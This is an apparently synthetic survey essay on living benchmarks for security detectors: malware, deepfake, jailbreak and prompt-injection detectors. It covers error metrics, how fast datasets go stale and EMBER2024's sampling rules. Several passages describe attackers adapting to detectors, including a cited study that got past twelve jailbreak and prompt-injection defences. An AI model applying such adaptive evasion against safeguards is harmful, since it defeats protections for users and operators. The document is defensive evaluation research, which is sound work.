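# Living benchmark datasets for detectors that face adapting attackers

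## Detectors, adapting attackers and the case for a shared benchmark

In computer security, a detector classifies an input as an attack or as benign. The input may be a file, a web page, a flow of network traffic, a recording, or a chatbot prompt. Antivirus software and phishing filters are familiar examples. Newer detectors look for deepfakes or for jailbreak prompts, which people write to bypass a chatbot's safety training. Developers build most detectors today with machine learning. They collect past examples, label each one as attack or benign, and fit a model that scores each new input. An input that scores above a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

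Researchers measure a detector by running it on a benchmark, a shared test dataset with known labels, and counting its mistakes. Benchmarks become less useful as attackers change their methods. A living benchmark is one that its maintainers update on a schedule, under published rules, to keep up with those changes. Each dated version is called a release and has its own fixed data, labels, feature code and scoring rules.

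### How a detector differs from an ordinary classifier

An ordinary classifier sorts things that do not react to it. For example, people do not change how they write the digit seven when a post office installs a better reading machine. By contrast, *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) describes how spammers responded to filters by misspelling the words that gave them away, replacing them with synonyms, or padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail.

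*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) summarises how Dalvi and colleagues framed this situation as a game. The classifier learns a rule for labelling inputs, and the adversary changes an attack x into x′ = A(x) so that the rule labels it benign. Each player looks for the strategy with the highest net utility, which falls for the classifier with each feature it measures and for the adversary with each alteration it makes. A classifier that does not account for the adversary can do much worse than its designers expect.

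The two classes therefore differ in kind. In the model of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), normal use is random and comes from outside the game, while the attacker chooses what the attack class looks like. The attacker weighs the gain from an attack against the penalty for being caught, and the defender weighs catches against false alarms. These aims are not exact opposites, and an attacker who still profits under the current detector has little reason to change. An adapting attacker, someone who changes methods in response to the detectors they meet, does so when the change is worthwhile. Attacks can change quickly. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Benign inputs also change, as people install new software or ask chatbots for new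 things, but nobody changes them to fool a detector. The usual word for all such change, whatever its cause, is drift.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector's false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags as attacks, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so either rate means little without the other. Researchers often fix the false positive rate and report the false negative rate at that setting. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), for instance, Meta's jailbreak detector PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%.

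An alarm's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. The error rates in the table come from *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a malware benchmark whose test set holds 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files. The paper's example detector caught 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false positive rate. The top row applies those rates to the test set, and the lower rows keep the same rates and benign files but assume fewer attacks.

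| Attacks per benign file | Attacks | Caught | Missed | Benign files flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (the test set) | 303,000 | 286,274 | 16,726 | 3,030 | 99.0% |
| 1 to 100 | 3,030 | 2,863 | 167 | 3,030 | 48.6% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 303 | 286 | 17 | 3,030 | 8.6% |

Nothing about the detector changes between the rows, yet in the last one more than nine alarms in ten are false. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through a harsher case. He imagined a small computer site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real equals the rate of true alarms divided by the rate of all alarms:

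P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) · P(alarm | attack) + P(benign) · P(alarm | benign)]

If a detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If the same detector raises one false alarm per 1,000 benign records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and the person on duty will probably stop checking them. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's performance more than missed attacks do.

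Two summary measures cover all thresholds. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It does not depend on the base rate. PR AUC averages precision (the share of alarms that are real) over every level of recall (the share of attacks caught), and it falls as attacks become rarer. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends precision and recall for rare attacks because a ROC curve can look excellent when the detector would be unusable in practice.

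The EMBER2024 results show how much ROC AUC and PR AUC can differ. On the main test set, the detector scored 0.9969 for ROC AUC and 0.9971 for PR AUC. Joyce and colleagues then replaced the malware with a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that antivirus products had at first missed. ROC AUC fell to 0.9542 and PR AUC to 0.5722. The challenge files are more evasive, but they also make up only 2% of the total, compared with half for the malware in the main test set. Random guessing would score about 0.5 for PR AUC on the main test set and 0.02 on the second, so not all of the drop reflects evasion.

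Accuracy, the share of all inputs that a detector labels correctly, hides even more. Arp and colleagues trained and tested an Android malware detector on 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, then repeated this with malware from Google's store. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. One of the detector's strongest clues had been the address of Google's store, so to a fair extent it had learned to recognize where apps came from.

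### The case for sharing

That experiment also shows why results on private datasets are so hard to compare. Changing the data moved the score by more than many new methods do. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, reviewed studies that rank intrusion-detection algorithms. One puts random forests first, another deep feed-forward networks, and a third recurrent networks. Le attributes the contradiction to the studies' designs, which differ in every respect known to affect the score. If this is right, shared data will solve only part of the problem, and a benchmark also needs shared rules for splitting and scoring.

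Malware research before 2018 lacked a shared benchmark. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) describes PE-Miner, a much-cited detector that aimed to catch over 99% of malware with under 1% false positives. Its developers never published their benign files, and later detectors were never properly compared with it. Adobe released a malware classifier but not its training data. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their own public test set, it flagged 53% of the benign files and missed 8% of the malware. They could not tell whether the errors came from old or biased training data, but because the test set was public, anyone could verify that the classifier was a poor baseline for comparison.

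Access to data is a separate argument for a shared benchmark. Large security companies gather fresh malware from their customers' machines and exchange it among themselves, as Joyce and colleagues note, while an independent researcher may not be able to afford a commercial feed. Endgame's *Introducing Ember* lists personal data, sensitive network details and intellectual property as reasons for companies not to publish what they collect. Copyright often protects benign programs, and VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, forbids its customers to pass files on. Giving working malware to people who do not know how to store it also carries some danger. EMBER therefore contains measurements, a label and a digital fingerprint for each file, but not the file itself.

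In April 2022 the testing company AV-Test reported that products caught 99.8% of brand-new malware on average, and gave 17 of 20 products full marks. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors in a US Navy contest, using 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Seven of the eight caught only about half the malware, though their alarms were almost always right. On about 1,000 malicious programs that nobody had seen before, detectors that relied on signatures of known malware caught about 4%. Part of the gap between the two tests comes from the choice of files, because the Navy test covered many file types and some products check little beyond programs and Office documents. The contest rules required the researchers to keep every vendor anonymous, so buyers can't tell from the paper which products those are.

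Public test results can make it possible to check a claim, as they did in the neighbouring field of AI-text detection. Workado sold its detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), that figure came from tests on academic text. On the ordinary prose that customers submitted, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised AI-written text 53.2% of the time. The FTC could cite these numbers because the students who built the underlying model had posted them online. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of such products without competent and reliable evidence.

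### Testing on live traffic instead

Testing detectors where they are deployed measures their accuracy better than testing them on a dataset, and the evidence for this is strong. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied detectors that monitor what a program does when it runs. Researchers usually train and test these in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files, where the detectors catch about 95% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. On records from real users' computers, the same kind of detector caught about 17%. Training on such records raised this to about 49%.

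Two causes account for much of the fall. In a real product, simpler checks deal with the easy files first, so the behavioural detector sees only what is left. Accounting for this alone lowered the 95% to about 60%. Programs also behave differently on real machines than in a sandbox. A benchmark can partly reproduce the effect of the earlier checks by including malware that other tools missed. Reproducing behaviour on real machines is much harder, and security vendors own most of the records of it.

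Privacy is the main obstacle to testing detectors on live traffic. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test of a jailbreak detector would use a chatbot provider's traffic, but that data privacy restrictions make this unfeasible. Public traffic avoids this problem. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested detectors of malicious software packages on new uploads to PyPI, the public library of Python code, over two periods covering 48,712 and 38,567 packages. The researchers took their labels from two public databases of malicious packages and checked by hand everything that the detectors flagged. A malicious package that was in neither database and that no detector flagged would still have counted as benign, so even a live test can undercount the malicious packages that detectors miss.

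Live testing is also hard to repeat. Detectors tested in different months face different attacks, and nobody can rerun the earlier test unless someone kept the data. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents that look for security flaws. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and adding a live set. The same compromise seems sensible for detectors, with live tests inside companies used to check the public benchmark's results.

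### What EMBER did for its field

EMBER is the best example of what a shared benchmark can achieve. Endgame, a security company, released it in 2018 with measurements from 1.1 million Windows files, code for taking the same measurements from new files, and a simple detector for others to beat. That detector outscored MalConv, a then-recent deep-learning model, with a ROC AUC of 0.9991 against 0.9982.

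The EMBER2024 paper counts over 600 citations of the original EMBER dataset, from more than 350 institutions on six continents, in a field that EMBER's authors had considered niche. In a sample of the citing papers, 82% of affiliations were academic and 18% industrial. About 36% of the papers worked on defences, 18% on attacks, and 19% presented further benchmark datasets. Teachers also use EMBER, from high school to graduate school. These are the authors' own figures, and citations cannot show that detectors improved. But they leave little doubt that researchers had wanted such a dataset.

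New editions have been slow to arrive despite the demand. The dataset's second edition is dated 2018 and the next 2024, an update its makers call overdue. Researchers also keep using old data after a new edition is out. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) still used the 2018 files in its experiments. Intrusion detection had a similar problem earlier. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to datasets that were obsolete within two years but stayed in wide use for over a decade.

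### Four ways to build a benchmark

The simplest design is the one-off dataset, which researchers publish once and don't update. JailbreaksOverTime, for example, has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023. Its samples are dated, so researchers can train a detector on the first month and track its errors over the following nine, but it contains no jailbreaks from 2024 onwards. One-off datasets are cheap and easy to cite, and every later paper can use exactly the same test.

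A series of releases keeps that advantage for each edition while adding new material. EMBER became a very irregular series. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that scan source code for security flaws, has a more deliberate system. Its maintainers compute an identifier from the labels, the exact code versions and the prompts, and report every score against a named version. When they correct a label or add code, the identifier changes and the old results remain valid for the old version. LiveBench, a test for language models, changes gradually, replacing about a sixth of its questions each month and all of them in about half a year, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims.

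A continuous feed has no editions. VirusShare offers more than 41 million malicious files and regularly adds more, but it has no benign ones, so researchers cannot measure a false positive rate with it. AndroZoo, a growing collection of Android apps, includes both malicious and benign ones; it held over 11 million when Arp and colleagues described it. Feeds are fresh, but researchers who draw from one on different days have different test sets, and their scores are comparable only if they publish lists of the samples they drew. A feed therefore works better as a source of samples for releases than as a benchmark itself.

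In a standing evaluation on hidden test data, the organisers keep the data and researchers send in their detectors. Kaya and colleagues run one with their records from real computers, which lets outsiders make use of private data and keeps attackers from studying the test. So far, all six entries on its leaderboard are the organisers' own, from March 2025. The records cover only six months, and hidden data still goes out of date. A living benchmark would require organisers to collect new records and issue them as dated releases, perhaps publishing one part and holding back another.

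## How detection datasets go stale, and how fast

A dataset is stale when detectors' scores on it no longer predict how well they handle current inputs. This can happen through drift, when attackers invent new kinds of attack, benign inputs change, or attacks become more or less common. The remedy for drift is newer data. A dataset can also go stale even without drift if developers tune their detectors to it, in which case they need to be tested on data the developers have not seen.

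### The causes in terms of probability

Let x stand for an input as the detector receives it, usually as a list of measurements, and let y stand for its label, attack or benign. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, p(y) gives the proportions of the two labels, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for an input with those measurements. The base rate is p(attack). All inputs together are a mixture of the two classes:

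p(x) = p(attack) · p(x | attack) + p(benign) · p(x | benign)

A new type of attack changes p(x | attack). New apps, or new uses for a chatbot, change p(x | benign). A wave of attacks changes p(attack). Any of these normally changes p(x), and each can also change p(y|x), because by Bayes' theorem

p(attack | x) = p(attack) · p(x | attack) / p(x)

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) follows common usage in calling drift virtual if only p(x) changes, real if only p(y|x) changes, and hybrid if both change. Under virtual drift, old samples are still labeled correctly but no longer cover everything the detector encounters. Under real drift, some old labels are now wrong, so adding more old data can make the detector worse.

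Which kind occurs depends partly on what x contains. Piet and colleagues assume that p(y|x) stays fixed for jailbreaks, since a given prompt keeps its label. That is reasonable when x is the full text of the prompt. A malware detector often receives only measurements, and a harmful app and a harmless one can have the same measurements. If legitimate apps begin to request a permission that mostly malware used to request, p(y|x) changes even though every app keeps its label. (Antivirus verdicts on a single file can change too, but that is a problem of labelling.)

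Error rates help separate these causes. At a fixed threshold, the false negative rate depends only on p(x | attack) and the false positive rate only on p(x | benign). Malware papers often instead report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which also depends on the base rate, the share of files that are attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, the EMBER2024 detector has an F1 of 0.97 when attacks and benign files are equally common, but 0.64 when there is one attack per 100 benign files. A fall in F1 is therefore weak evidence that attacks have changed, unless the false negative rate has also risen.

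Changes in benign inputs get less attention than new attacks, but they can ruin a detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. One detector flagged 72% of harmless prompts when they were wrapped in JSON, a common data format, and 92% when they began with something that looked like an instruction. These changes were artificial, so they show how fragile the detector is but not how fast real prompts change. Still, software sends language models a lot of text in such formats, and a benchmark that renewed only its attacks would miss the problem.

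Tuning to the test works differently, since none of the probabilities change. Suppose 20 teams have detectors with a true accuracy of 80% and test them on the same 800 samples. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If their errors are independent, the best detector will score about 82.6%, and that is the result most likely to be published. The effect is larger when teams try more variants or the test is small. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, ran 100 trials per model and chose settings by accuracy on the test samples, of which there were only 40 per model. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance.

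Detectors can also learn quirks of a dataset that are unrelated to attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work on malicious-prompt detectors in which ordinary splits inflated AUC by several points compared with testing on a dataset left out of training. Newer samples from the same source may well carry the same quirks, so renewing the dataset does not fix the problem by itself.

### Old data and attackers who respond

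Researchers usually measure drift by training a detector on old samples and testing it on later ones. The people who made the later attacks never faced that detector. They were responding to the antivirus products, phone updates and chatbot safety training of their day, or changed for other reasons. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker either does not know about the detector or does not try to get around it.

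Attackers also adapt to widely used detectors, which is harsher than drift alone. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. An archive of attacks collected before a detector existed cannot show how attackers would have adapted to it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) therefore treats drift and adaptive attack as separate tests that a detector should face before deployment. It cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one.

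Drift and targeted attacks also need different remedies. In *REPLICANT* (2026), retraining on newly labelled samples recovered part of the accuracy malware detectors had lost to drift, but it barely lowered a targeted attacker's success rate. A living benchmark will include attackers' responses to a detector only after that detector is widely used and the altered attacks reach the collection. Until then, its scores measure how well the detector performs against attacks aimed at other products.

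### Android malware

The longest record of decay comes from Android. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered just over a million apps from AndroZoo, about 37% of them malware, dated 2013 to 2025 with 2015 missing. They trained four standard detectors on 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year to test on the same period, and ran the detectors unchanged on everything later. They repeated this on API Graph, an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, with 2012 as the training year. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

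| Dataset and test period | F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| LAMDA, 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| LAMDA, 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |
| API Graph, 2013 | 86.0% | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| API Graph, 2014 | 66.8% | 47.7% | 0.5% |
| API Graph, 2015–2018 | 68.2% | 45.0% | 0.6% |

On LAMDA, almost all of the loss in performance comes from missed malware. The false positive rate fell, so benign apps did not become harder to recognise. Malware was scarce in the 2017 data and again from 2023 to 2025. Scarcity alone lowers F1, but it does not affect the false negative rate, so it cannot explain why the trained detector went from missing one malicious app in 57 to missing about half, and later nearly two thirds.

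F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022, and fell again from 2023 to 2024. A steady drift away from 2014 malware would not have produced the recovery. A likely reason for the swings is turnover among malware families, which are groups of related programs. Haque and colleagues found only ten families that appear in every year of the dataset up to 2024. Most kept much the same features throughout, but a few, such as umpay, changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. A detector's score in a given year thus depends on its age and on which families are active.

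API Graph shows milder drift, with F1 falling by 19 points in the first year and then leveling off. Haque and colleagues take this as evidence that LAMDA is the more demanding benchmark. It probably is, but LAMDA's baseline comes from the same years as its training data, while API Graph's comes from the year after. The detector was already missing 22% of malware that year, so some of API Graph's decay happened before the first measurement. The later false negative rates, 45% and 64%, are closer together than the falls in F1 suggest, and API Graph also covers a shorter gap.

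Other Android studies also find that detectors get worse over time, but at different speeds. *Moirae* (2026) tested detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and the accuracy of one of them fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps. The paper also presents a system of AI agents that runs each app and judges its behaviour without training on older samples. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, though it missed about 23% of malware on 2021 apps. The training data of the language models behind such a system may have included information about malware from those years, so this is not quite a test on unseen attacks. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also found a clear decline as the gap between training and testing grew. Detectors that combined several kinds of measurement held up better over long gaps than any that used one kind.

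In *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, which used Android apps from 2008 to 2020, retraining on all the data accumulated so far raised accuracy on later years but did not restore it to the same-year level. In discussing detectors under attack, the paper suggests that samples from early years may hold back adaptation to new malware and new benign apps. One would expect this if part of the drift is real and not just virtual.

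### Jailbreak prompts

For jailbreaks, decay over months is smaller. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the first month of JailbreaksOverTime and ran it unchanged on the following nine months. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, which is still low but more than 25 times as high.

Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this, and it needed no new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate, this self-trained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged one. Retraining weekly on human labels did no better.

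Self-training works only if each version of the detector can still recognise most of the attacks that come next. A self-trained detector that started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false positive rate when retrained weekly. When retrained monthly, it missed 4.4%, hardly better than the 4.5% missed by a detector that was never retrained. With human labels, the detector missed 0.2% on either schedule.

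The self-trained detector also failed on new kinds of attack. The researchers generated jailbreaks with two automated methods that do not appear in the dataset. Of the prompts that drew a harmful answer, the detector caught 14% for one method and 10% for the other. A second system, which ignores a suspicious prompt's wording and checks whether it makes a chatbot answer a range of harmful questions, caught 79% and 51%. Its performance did not decline over the ten months.

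The 5.5% figure is rough because about 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten a day. Half the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time prompts that were gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. Much of the measured drift therefore comes from changes in the popularity of a small set of public prompts. Private jailbreaks could change faster, and the dataset leaves out attacks spread over several messages or written for a single harmful request.

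### Deepfakes

Deepfake detectors show the fastest decay, though some of the apparent ageing has other causes. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, a study from the Alan Turing Institute. They used two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of real and faked videos of people talking to a webcam. They estimate that the tools used for the second version's fakes are about six months newer, and no exact tool appears in both versions.

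A detector trained on the older version caught 98.7% of fakes from that version and 64.2% of the newer ones. Its ROC AUC fell less, from 0.997 to 0.902, because most new fakes still scored higher than most real videos, even though many scored below the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these but also flag more real videos.

About half the newer fakes in the test were made with software that animates a single still picture, a type missing from the older data. The 34-point fall therefore reflects both better versions of known techniques and a technique the detector wasn't trained on. Richings and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. A detector trained on the newer version caught 97.8% of the older fakes but wrongly flagged 24% of the older real videos. Real webcam footage does not become outdated in six months, so the two versions must differ in other ways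 too, perhaps in the people they show. This matters less for the original test, because the older detector flagged only about 4% of the newer real videos.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had encountered online and flagged as suspicious in 2024, either on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. Nine open-source detectors had ROC AUC scores between 0.87 and 1.00 on the test sets in their original papers, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new data. The paper reports an average relative fall of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Its scores for the individual video detectors give a fall of about 41%, but by either figure those detectors perform close to chance.

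This fall is too large to attribute to age alone. People tend to flag what they can't judge for themselves, so both the real and the fake items are harder than average. The collection also covers 52 languages and includes videos in which only one of several faces is fake. The original test sets may also have been too easy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites work in which apparently high accuracy came from traces of image compression rather than signs of forgery.

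One comparison within Deepfake-Eval-2024 comes closer to isolating the effect of new technology. Two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technique behind OpenAI's Sora, than on the rest. After the detectors were trained on part of the dataset, the gap shrank to 5.4%. Their accuracy remained poor on videos with fakery outside the face, which suggests a design flaw that newer training data will not fix.

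*PulseGuard* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for a detector that looks for signs of a pulse in the face. Its ROC AUC was 0.999 on face-swaps from around 2020 and 0.576 on current talking-face fakes, ranging from 0.384 to 0.716 depending on the tool. Part of the problem was an old face-finding component that handled turned heads badly.

### Windows malware

In contrast, the evidence from Windows malware suggests little decay over short periods. Joyce and colleagues trained the EMBER2024 detector on 52 weeks of files, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on the next 12 weeks. Its ROC AUC was 0.9969, which is too high for performance to have decayed much. They conclude that the features resist drift over short periods. They report one score for all 12 weeks rather than a curve over time, so their conclusion depends on that score being high. They also removed near-duplicates only within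 each week, so close copies of training files could appear in the test set.

New malware families were harder to detect. The test period contained 2,709 files from 75 families with no examples in the training data. Joyce and colleagues mixed these with the 303,000 benign test files, and the detector scored 0.899 for PR AUC. This score can't be compared fairly with the main test's, because malware made up less than 1% of these files but half of the main test. The challenge set is a better comparison. The detector scored only 0.572 there, even though malware was more than twice as common as in the new-family test. Belonging to a new family seems to have hurt detection much less than whatever let the challenge files past antivirus products.

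These new families made up under 1% of the malware in the test, which helps explain the high overall score. Most malware in any given month is a variant of a family the detector already knows, so the average score can stay high even when the detector does noticeably worse on new families.

Over a longer period the decay becomes visible, but it is still slow. *AsmRAG* (2026) divided a test set into four periods, from June 2023 to December 2024. The F1 of an EMBER detector fell from 0.948 in the first period to 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 in the next three. This decline is much milder than the collapse on Android. The difference in platform may explain this, but the detectors' features, the mix of families and the length of the gap also differ, and no study here separates these factors.

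### Newer detectors on an older test

A fixed detector usually does worse on newer data. A fixed test also goes stale, sometimes quickly, as newer detectors do better on it. After training on 60% of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the three open-source image detectors that Chandra and colleagues tried were 61% to 69% accurate on the rest. The best commercial product was 82% accurate. Later in 2025, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung) reported 81% on the same split with the simplest of the three approaches. Its authors chose better training settings and retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer.

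An 18-point gain on 789 test images is far too large to be due to chance. The first scores therefore understated what open-source methods could do, and part of the new benchmark's apparent difficulty came from poorly tuned baselines. But the detectors were trained on 2024 images and tested on others from the same collection. The result shows that they can learn to detect current fakes when given examples, but not how well they would detect fakes from 2025.

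By July 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) had reported a ROC AUC of 0.915 on the same collection of images. In the original tests, the best commercial product scored 0.90 and the best open-source detector, without retraining, scored 0.56. The new system's lead over the commercial product is within the margin of error, and its developers had about two more years than the 2024 forgers to study the fakes of that period. A detector in 2026 should at least score high on fakes from 2024, but a high score on them is little evidence that it can handle the fakes circulating now.

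### How often to renew

Dividing each loss by the time between the two tests gives a crude comparison of the speeds of decay. The table gives the results for four of the measurements, using the time between the midpoints of the test periods where those periods are long.

| Attacks | Measure | Change in points | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video (Richings and colleagues) | False negative rate | +34.6 | about 6 | 5.8 |
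| Android malware (Haque and colleagues) | False negative rate | +48.8 | about 30 | 1.6 |
| Jailbreaks (Piet and colleagues) | False negative rate | +5.3 | 9 | 0.6 |
| Windows malware (*AsmRAG*) | F1 | −4.3 | about 13 | 0.3 |

These averages assume a steady decline, which the Android results contradict, and F1 is not the same measure as the false negative rate. They are still good enough to show that no single schedule suits every kind of detector. If a benchmark's users can tolerate an error of two points, a jailbreak dataset lasts about three months and a Windows malware dataset about six. The same calculation gives a deepfake dataset less than two weeks, which is misleading because the loss probably comes in jumps when new tools spread.

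How fast a dataset goes stale seems to depend mainly on how much of the incoming material is of a new type. Variants of known attacks reduce a detector's performance only slightly, as EMBER2024 and the self-trained jailbreak detector show, whereas a new method can defeat it at once. The rate also depends on which features the detector uses. Malware that contacts its operators through automatically generated web addresses is an extreme case, since its developers can change every address by replacing the generating algorithm. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three detectors of such addresses on data up to 2025, and their false negative rates rose sharply as the training data aged. Features based on what an attack has to do, such as making a chatbot give harmful answers, should stay useful for longer.

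Because decay comes in jumps, a fixed release schedule will sometimes be too slow. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared retraining at every step with retraining only when a statistical check found that incoming samples had changed. Retraining only after a detected change was nearly as accurate and required far fewer retrained models. The study is modest support for using such checks in a benchmark, because it tuned on the test samples and tested whether models could tell one malware family from another, with no benign apps included. It would still be sensible for maintainers to collect samples continuously and release a new version early when the samples look different or a known detector suddenly does badly on them.

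As a starting point, the evidence supports a release every three months for jailbreaks and at least two a year for deepfakes, with an extra deepfake release whenever a new generation method becomes popular. For Android malware, one or two releases a year would catch shifts like the one in 2017 soon after they happen. A yearly release is probably enough for Windows malware in general, provided that new families and evasive files have their own test sets, which maintainers renew more often.

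## Collecting new samples for each release

A release schedule helps only if maintainers choose samples the same way for each release. If the selection method changes, detectors' scores will change even when attackers have done nothing new. Maintainers therefore need fixed rules for where to look, how many samples of each kind to take, and which ones to leave out. EMBER2024 is a good example because both its rules and the code that applies them are public.

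### EMBER2024's weekly intake

Joyce and colleagues collected files for 64 weeks, from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024. Each day they identified files submitted to VirusTotal for the first time and fetched the scan results within 24 hours. Because antivirus verdicts change, they looked up every file again at least 90 days later and labelled it from the later results. They discarded files that were neither clearly malicious nor clearly benign.

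They then sorted each week's files by type and label and drew at random from each group to fill a fixed quota. The weekly quotas, which were the same for malicious and benign files, were 15,000 32-bit Windows programs, 5,000 64-bit ones, 2,500 programs for Microsoft's .NET framework, 2,000 Android apps, 500 PDFs and 250 Linux programs. That makes 50,500 files a week and 3,232,000 in all, not counting the separate challenge set.

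In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022) studied a year of VirusTotal's feed and counted about a million new files a day in late 2021. At that rate, EMBER2024 contains about 0.7% of the new files VirusTotal received during the period the dataset covers.

Many new files are slightly altered copies of one another, and a single program reissued thousands of times could fill much of a quota. Joyce and colleagues removed such copies with TLSH, a similarity hash. Similar files have similar TLSH values, whereas an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely when one byte of the file changes. The distance between two TLSH values indicates how much the files differ. They excluded any candidate at a distance of 30 or less from a file already chosen that week.

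The paper cites a false positive rate of 0.00181% for this threshold, or about one pair of unrelated files in 55,000. A candidate late in the week goes through nearly 50,000 comparisons, which at that rate would produce 0.9 false matches on average. False matches probably cluster among files built with the same tools, so many candidates would have none. The rule may still discard a fair number of unrelated files and leave software built with common tools underrepresented.

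Because the rule applies only within a week, maintainers of a living benchmark would also need to check each release for near-copies of files in earlier ones. Deleting every near-copy would make the test harder than real life, where attackers often reissue old programs. Marking these files would be better, because users could then compute scores with and without them.

Even after this filtering, 12 of the 6,787 families that Joyce and colleagues identified make up 34% of the malware, with more than 10,000 files each. Another 3,124 families have five files or fewer. A detector's overall score therefore depends heavily on those 12 families.

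The published code retrieves VirusTotal reports, labels files, removes near-duplicates, fills the quotas and downloads the selected files. Anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal can run it on later weeks, so another group could continue the series. This may be the project's most useful contribution, given the six years between EMBER's second and third editions. The weakness is that everything, including the dates, depends on one company's service.

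### How new a new file is

VirusTotal's first-seen date shows only that a file existed by then. Van Liebergen and colleagues report that files reach VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appear on users' computers, which suggests that the date is usually close. But that median excludes files that never reach VirusTotal. Raff and Kapoor (2026) report in *Trouble With Time* that security companies know of samples that existed for months or years without entering any service like VirusTotal. They also cite older work in which an antivirus company saw samples up to 100 days before they reached VirusTotal. So some of the "new" files in a test set may be older than the training data.

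Windows programs carry their own compilation date, but it can be inaccurate. Raff and Kapoor compared these dates with the first-seen dates in EMBER2024 and found large disagreements about as often in benign programs as in malicious ones. Some attackers falsify the date, but ordinary build tools can also replace it so that repeated builds give identical files. They also trained several kinds of model to estimate when a file was first seen. The models' errors were as long as a substantial part of the collection period, and none could order the files by date well enough to be useful. For now, a benchmark of this kind needs an outside record of when files appeared.

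### The cost of equal weeks

Joyce and colleagues took the same number of files every week to help researchers study drift. The number of new files on VirusTotal varies a lot from day to day, with a standard deviation of 382,000 around a mean of 1.03 million in the month for which van Liebergen and colleagues had complete data. With fixed quotas, a score for one week is about as precise as a score for the next, and because half the files are always malicious, a change in the base rate cannot move F1 or PR AUC.

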